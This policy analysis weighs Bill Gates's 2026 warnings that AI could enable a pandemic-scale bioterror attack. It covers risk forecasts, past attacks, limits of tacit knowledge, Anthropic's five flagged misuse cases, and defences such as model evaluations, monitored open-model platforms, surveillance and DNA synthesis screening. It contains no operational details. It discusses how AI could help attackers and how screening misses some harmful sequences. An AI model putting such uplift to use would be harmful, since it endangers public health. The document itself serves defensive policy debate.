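Their answer supports Gates's sense that AI matters, but it falls well short of his multiple. The 1.5% equals the table's lowest figure for a billion-death attack, yet the experts were forecasting an event that might be 10,000 times smaller. Almost every epidemic they had in mind would have to kill a billion people for expected deaths to reach Gates's level. Natural pandemics have also passed the survey's lower threshold of 100,000 deaths five times in a little over a century, with influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 and then COVID-19. That is a rate of between 4% and 5% a year, and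 the experts' figure for human-caused epidemics, even with highly capable AI, is about a third of it.

Most of the experts expected that no model would reach the assumed level before 2030, but one had reached it by the spring of 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts imply that the risk has been near 1.5% since then, wherever the protections are missing. But the experts probably assumed that other technology, such as laboratory robots and design software, would also have improved by the time a model reached that level. They may also have overrated what the test measures, since novices using AI in Hong's laboratory trial did far worse than the models' exam scores would suggest. On the other hand, today's models are much stronger than those of early 2025, which is a reason to think the risk is higher. The survey is best read as evidence that informed people expected the risk to increase severalfold,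 and its exact percentages deserve much less weight.

Forecasting skill is also of limited help here. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, so they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on an event with a 0.3% chance each year. Even ten years without such an epidemic would barely help to tell a 0.3% annual risk from a 1.5% one, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher.

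### Past attacks

Some specialists who doubted Gates in 2017 cited the history of terrorism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017) argued that few terrorists had ever contemplated using biological agents, and that the tiny number of incidents showed how difficult such weapons are to use. It said terrorists "tend to be conservative" and prefer weapons that have worked before. The World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates thinks this is one of the greatest threats to humanity* (2017) reported that George Poste, a scientist who had advised the American government on biodefence, also thought a serious attack unlikely because it would be so complex. He considered a dangerous natural outbreak very likely, with consequences just as severe.

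The best-known failure is that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that wanted to bring about an apocalypse. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money and members with scientific training. In the first half of the 1990s it ran a biological weapons programme and attempted several releases in and around Tokyo. Investigators have linked no deaths to these attempts. The group's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which used a chemical weapon, nerve gas, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

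The anthrax letters posted to American news organisations and two senators in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history was the work of a specialist whose years of experience and excellent laboratory would have left him with little need for a chatbot's help.

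The anthrax letters killed five people, even though the attacker had those advantages. Anthrax does not normally pass from one person to another, so the letters are a poor guide to how many people a contagious disease would kill. But they do undermine the assumption that people with the skill to carry out an attack never want to.

In the past fifty years, terrorists have not caused an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If they had had a 6% chance of doing so each year, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that time. A past yearly chance much above 6% is therefore hard to believe, but 0.3% and 1.5% are both possible. If Gates is right that AI changed the odds in early 2026, the record before then doesn't show how high the risk is now.

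History is more informative about how often people attempt biological attacks. Perhaps one group or person in a decade has made a serious attempt, and most of them were not trying to start a pandemic. If that rate held, a 1.5% yearly chance of a billion deaths would mean that about one attempt in seven killed that many people. Anyone who thinks that success rate is too high but still accepts Gates's multiple must expect AI to greatly increase the number of attempts.

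Better AI models might lead more groups to attempt biological attacks, depending on why attempts have been so rare. Groups that avoided biology because it was difficult could change their minds once it became easier. Others may have avoided it because a pandemic would also kill their own supporters, or because bombs and guns served their purposes well enough. Those groups would have no new reason to try just because a better model was available.

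### Whether AI can replace practical experience

In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the fullest case that biological weapons are harder to build than they look. She studied the large American and Soviet programmes and smaller efforts, including Aum's. She argued that written instructions contain only part of what a weapons maker needs, and that the rest is tacit knowledge, which is lost when a team breaks up. When Soviet officials sent a weapon's documentation to a new plant, they found that they had to send experienced staff as well.

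In her account, management mattered as much as skill. Scientists solve problems by talking to one another, and a secret programme prevents this by keeping them apart. It is even harder for a terrorist group, which must hide from the police and cannot advertise for specialists. This is why a state with thousands of employees could succeed where a rich and determined cult failed, and why the spread of scientific papers and cheaper equipment, which worried many people before AI did, had not produced a wave of attacks.

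The reply is that AI, unlike a library, can answer questions. If an experiment goes wrong, a user can describe what happened and a model can suggest a cause. The Belfer Center says AI tools can reduce the "expertise, time, cost, and iterations" needed to design or make a biological weapon. Fewer iterations matter because people without a teacher normally learn by failing repeatedly, which is expensive and hard to hide.

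Much of this disagreement depends on what tacit knowledge consists of. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes knowledge that people could write down but haven't, bodily skill such as a steady hand, and knowledge that exists only in the life of a group. A model should do best with what experts could explain if asked, such as the small precautions they leave out of published methods. It can describe a bodily skill, but the user still has to practise. It might help with only some of the organisational problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described. It can't make a paranoid leader listen to bad news, but if it lets a group work with fewer specialists, the group has fewer people to recruit, coordinate and keep quiet.

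Aum's history can support either side of the argument. Its scientists made basic errors that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, including at least one release of a strain too weak to cause disease. But the group already had trained people who could have consulted the literature, and it was badly run in ways unrelated to a lack of information.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks the field has worried about the wrong people. In a January 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biology and made trained biologists better at relevant tasks. The tacit-knowledge argument applies less to these biologists, because they already have bench skills and may lack only expertise in a neighbouring speciality. They are fewer than the untrained amateurs in Gates's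 August essay, and most would risk their careers or be noticed by colleagues if they attempted an attack. But by helping them, AI could still raise the total risk a good deal, even if no beginner ever succeeds.

### Five cases at Anthropic

All these estimates are weakest on how many people are now trying to carry out an attack. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which users' work with Claude could have supported biological weapons. Such reports provide some of the few direct observations of possible misuse, because an AI company sees requests that would never reach the police or a scientific journal.

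The phrase "could have supported" describes the work without specifying what the person wanted. Vaccine researchers study how pathogens infect cells and evade immunity, so some of their questions look the same as an attacker's. A conversation also doesn't show whether the user had a laboratory, whether the advice was correct or whether anyone acted on it. The five cases therefore can't be counted as five attempted attacks, and they don't show whether an attempt would have worked.

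The five cases can't be used to calculate a rate either. The relevant total is the number of people with harmful aims, which nobody knows, not Claude's many millions of conversations. Anthropic may have flagged some innocent researchers and missed users who hid their purpose or spread their questions over several accounts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any company, so the people Gates fears most would not appear in a count like this.

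## The defences Gates proposes and how specialists judge them

For most of 2026 Gates called for new institutions without saying much about the laws behind them. In early December he published an open letter to the incoming Congress with seven steps for its first 100 days. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now*, called it a rare request for specific domestic legislation from a man whose political work has centred on global health. Three of the steps bear on biology: safety checks on the most powerful models, one office in charge of AI policy, and stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks.

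### Safety checks before release

Gates would require developers of the most advanced models to share their safety evaluations with the government before release. The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026) lists biological risk, cyber risk and loss of control among the subjects these evaluations would cover, and adds that companies would report incidents in a standard way. Regulators would also gain the power to enforce restrictions. They now depend on companies' goodwill, because the June executive order provides only for voluntary tests up to 30 days before release and bars officials from turning them into a licensing scheme.

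OpenAI, one of the companies the rules would bind, has asked for something similar. It wants Congress to mandate testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that already pays for such tests has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too. Still, OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that the rules are unworkable.

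A duty to share evaluations still leaves each company to judge its own models, which outside reviewers disliked when Anthropic did it. The Belfer Center proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards. Auditors who depend on AI companies for business would have a reason to be lenient, so who chooses and pays them would matter a great deal.

Mandatory incident reporting could reveal cases that companies would otherwise keep private. Anthropic chose to publish its five cases of possible misuse, but another company could have withheld similar ones. If every company had to report, officials might notice that the same person had approached several of them. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A federal rule would cover the whole country, though not open-weight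 models that people run at home.

### One office in charge

Gates complains in the letter, as quoted by Faisal, that it is often unclear "who has the lead on bioterrorism defense". The health department develops vaccines, the Department of Homeland Security runs air sensors, the Commerce Department tests AI models and the FBI investigates attacks. Gates wants an executive-branch body that can direct AI policy across all such agencies. When GeekWire asked in August whether he had taken his ideas to the administration, he replied, "you could tell me who at the White House I should be talking to".

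Biosecurity specialists share the complaint, but some propose a different solution. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) calls on Trump to restore the White House's biodefence capacity and update the national strategies. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in a 2022 law, but the Trump administration left it almost without staff in 2025. A new AI office could also end up with almost no staff. Even a strong one might not settle who leads on bioterrorism, because most of the work of stopping an outbreak has nothing to do with AI.

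Mauroni is more impatient with the whole debate. He has followed American preparations for biological attack for two decades and thinks hardly anyone understands them as a whole (*Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, 2026). In *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (2026), he accuses officials and think tanks of ignoring what the government already does in order to promote ideas that "sound impressive but ultimately change nothing".

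A central office could also make AI testing less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If one body directs AI policy and also supervises the testers, a president who wants a model released can pressure them. Gates asks for independent safety benchmarks in the same step, but Congress would also have to protect the people who run the tests.

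### Monitored platforms for powerful open models

Gates would still let anyone download open models below a set level of ability. People could use and customise more capable models free of charge, but only on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still there, as Constantin reports from the interview with Klein. Under a matching prohibition in the letter, no developer could release a sufficiently powerful model in a form that lets users remove its safeguards.

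On such a platform, a cloud company would keep the model's parameters on its own servers. A hospital or start-up could send in data to adapt the model and use the adapted version over the internet, while software monitored for signs of misuse. Some AI companies already let customers adapt closed models this way.

Users would lose much of what attracts them to open models. A hospital that downloads a model can run it without sending patient records to anyone. Outside researchers can study the parameters, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the product. These advantages matter most in poor countries, where Gates expects AI to make up for shortages of doctors, teachers and farm advisers.

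The monitors would also make mistakes. Gates told Klein that Anthropic had set the filters on its Mythos and Fable models too high, so people who ask about cancer get a smaller model. A government-approved platform would also have to distinguish medicine from misuse, and a scientist it wrongly blocked could no longer download an equally capable model instead.

Gates has not said where the level should be. His example, models that can design new molecules, would cover a lot of ordinary drug-discovery software. Pannu (2025), a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asked Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing centre the authority to define the small subset of biological models that pose risks to society, so that officials could concentrate on those. This would burden far fewer scientists, but the centre would need enough money and expertise to keep the list current.

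The rule could cover only future releases, so Congress would have to pass it before the first model above the level came out. Even then, the danger from older models would grow, because people keep improving them with new data and software.

American law also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have released some of the strongest open ones. Gates responds by calling for international cooperation, and in the letter he urges progress with China on biological and cyber risks by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027. The summit is only a deadline for the talks, since China does not belong to the G7. In the August essay, which *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026) reproduces at length, he proposes an international body that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules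 and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

The ozone agreements are the most encouraging of these precedents. They succeeded partly because only a few companies made the harmful chemicals, and only a few can train the most capable AI models today. Nuclear inspection is a weaker precedent because inspectors can't count the copies of a model file the way they can weigh uranium. Any deal would therefore have to apply before a model is released. China has a self-interested reason to agree, because a contagious disease would reach its people wherever the attack began.

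### Early warning

Disease surveillance means routine testing of people, wastewater or air to detect an outbreak early. 凤凰网 reports that at the Financial Times summit in November, Gates asked the American government to lead a large-scale system that monitors air, wastewater and blood. In the letter, he asks for an early warning system that uses AI.

Air samplers can detect a release before anyone falls ill, but only near the sampler. Wastewater shows which pathogens people across a district are shedding, including people who never see a doctor. Blood samples contain antibodies from past infections, so they show how far a disease has already spread. Laboratories have traditionally tested for a set list of pathogens. A newer approach, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could reveal an organism that nobody was looking for. Defenders against an engineered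 pandemic need this ability. The method produces enormous amounts of data, and AI could help pick out the few suspicious sequences.

If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak 15 days sooner finds it at one thirty-second of the size. The Belfer Center expects wastewater monitoring, air sampling and sequencing to shorten the time between the first anomaly and a coordinated response. Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) describes an American government competition with up to $999,990 in prizes for AI that identifies biological threats in environmental data.

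False alarms are the main difficulty for a detection network. If a network tests 10,000 samples a day and wrongly raises the alarm once in every 100,000 tests, it will produce about 36 false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once a decade, officials will see about 365 false alarms for each true one, and they may well stop reacting. The United States has had a similar problem with BioWatch, a network of air samplers that it began installing in cities in 2003. By the end of 2014, BioWatch had produced 149 positive results, none of them from an attack. Specialists still disagree about whether to expand it. AI would help only if it reduced false alarms or sped up the second test that confirms a result.

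A disease surveillance project that Gates funded supports his point about muddled responsibility. His private office paid for the Seattle Flu Study, which collected nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms. Early in 2020 its researchers had a working test for the new coronavirus and wanted to use it on the swabs, but officials refused because the laboratory lacked certification for clinical work and the volunteers had not agreed to that use. After weeks without permission, the researchers tested the swabs anyway in late February and quickly found the virus in a local teenager who had not travelled abroad.

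### Vaccines and drugs

Gates has put more money into medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) than into any other defence on his list. His foundation helped to launch CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, with $100 million in January 2017, and pledged another $150 million in 2022. CEPI funds vaccines against diseases that offer companies little profit. In 2021 it adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, close to the 90 days Gates had asked for in Munich.

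Regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. Their estimate models a past pandemic, caused by a virus that turned out to be a fairly easy target for vaccines, and an attacker might choose a harder one.

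AI has so far helped most with vaccine design, the stage where the least time remains to be saved. Moderna and American government scientists designed their COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose in March 2020, and almost all the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing. A good computer-designed vaccine can still arrive late. Scientists at the University of Washington used software older than today's AI models to design the main particle of SKYCovione, a vaccine that the Gates Foundation and CEPI supported. South Korea approved the vaccine in June 2022, more than two years into the pandemic.

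To reach 100 days, CEPI and its partners need to do much of the work in advance: prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, factories that can switch products, and trial plans that regulators have already accepted. AI can help choose the prototypes and might reduce the number of failed candidates through better predictions, but it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond faster.

Some specialists think governments neglect this side of the problem. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange said there was too little investment in defensive technologies. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that the work is urgent because AI assistance can improve quickly, while factories, sensors and stockpiles take years to build. They recommend a series of defences that delay an attack, detect it, help people withstand it and then combat the disease. Good masks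 and filtered indoor air would help people withstand an outbreak before anyone had identified the pathogen or made a vaccine. The published summaries of Gates's seven steps do not mention masks or filtered air.

### Screening orders for DNA

In DNA synthesis screening, makers of custom DNA check who their customers are and what they order. It has become the measure that specialists and the AI industry most readily agree on. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists, security officials and DNA companies in an open letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory, according to Quartz (2026). Two policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, as The Decoder notes, but the signatories wanted the same rules for all suppliers and records that would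 let investigators trace an order.

Screening is attractive because it does not depend on controlling AI. Someone using an open-weight model without safeguards may still need to order physical material from a supplier, and screening happens at that point. It also does not interfere with most scientists' work, since few order anything that would cause concern.

Early in the year, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require sellers to screen both orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. Fortune (2026) described it in June as moving slowly through Congress. If it does not pass both chambers in the remaining weeks before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, whose members Gates is addressing.

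David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, warns that screening can fail and needs other controls behind it. According to AI CERTs, Microsoft found that 3% of the harmful sequences in a test still got past upgraded screening software. If a second, independent control stopped half of those, 1.5% would get through. This calculation holds only if the two controls fail for different reasons, which supports combining sequence screening with customer checks and model safeguards. The biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected such a combination to remove most of the added risk from AI.

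The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, took a similar view in its 2023 report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. The report recommended guardrails on AI models, an international forum to develop them, and the use of AI to prepare for pandemics, all of which resemble Gates's ideas. It also called for stronger controls at the point where a digital design becomes physical material, where DNA screening is the main control.

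Gates has not made screening a visible part of his programme. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, goes through the seven steps without mentioning it, and Quartz does not name him among the prominent signatories of the June letter. The call for stronger biological defences could include screening, and he has said nothing against it. If he does support the Senate bill, he could easily help by saying so, since it already has sponsors from both parties.

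Gates promised a memo on biological risk for 2026, which would be a natural place to take a position, but it seems not to have appeared by early December. The August essay and the letter to Congress each cover biology as one subject among many, and Faisal's account of Gates's earlier warnings this year lists only that essay and the January letter.

Another omission is attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to it and treats it as a deterrent. The prospect of being identified will not deter a group that expects to die in its own attack, but it might deter a government or a scientist with a career. Investigators in the anthrax case took almost seven years to reach their main suspect, so attribution could be much improved.

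### Triggers that governments agree in advance

Gates complained that the June framework set no clear threshold or response. Raj Panjabi shares this concern. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), he argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis.

A useful trigger would specify a finding, the response it requires and the official who must order that response. The company thresholds don't specify an official, and companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons. A trigger set in law would be harder to change quietly when a valuable model was about to meet it.

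Choosing which finding should trigger a response is difficult. A laboratory trial like Hong's can easily miss a real benefit, so a government that waited for one to show an effect might act too late. A trigger based on written virology exams would have activated in the spring of 2025, when models had not yet given novices much measurable help in the laboratory. Governments could tolerate this uncertainty if they required stronger evidence for stricter measures. A high exam score might lead to closer monitoring and more tests, while a ban on open release would need stronger results.

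### The dispute with the Trump administration

In November, Gates accused the White House of blocking international progress and said there was little point in other countries acting without the United States. In his view, the only question was how many bad incidents it would take to change the administration's mind.

Trump prefers that the AI industry regulate itself, a position Gates thinks is a poor one. Trump has also called an attempt to write AI guidelines for the G20 a globalist plot. Klein told Gates that the governing view in Washington was that product liability and companies' own interests would keep AI safe. Gates answered that drugs, aircraft and cars face safety rules as well as lawsuits.

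Liability is especially weak against the danger Gates describes. No company could pay the damages for a million deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damages exceed what the company is worth. Lawyers would also struggle to prove which model an attacker had used, and the developer of an open model might be abroad. The better argument for caution about regulation is that a bad rule could do harm. The Belfer Center warns that overreaching regulation could slow American biomedical research and AI, and the current tests for biological risk are so unreliable that Congress could easily write the wrong one into law.

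Gates's charge of obstruction is fair on rules for AI models, because American companies build many of the strongest models and an international standard without them would mean little. It is less fair on biology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for institutions that receive federal research funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. That September, Trump told the United Nations that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of AI. Mauroni also describes a recent agreement between the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health to develop countermeasures together. Other governments can monitor wastewater, pay for vaccines and regulate DNA suppliers without waiting for Washington.
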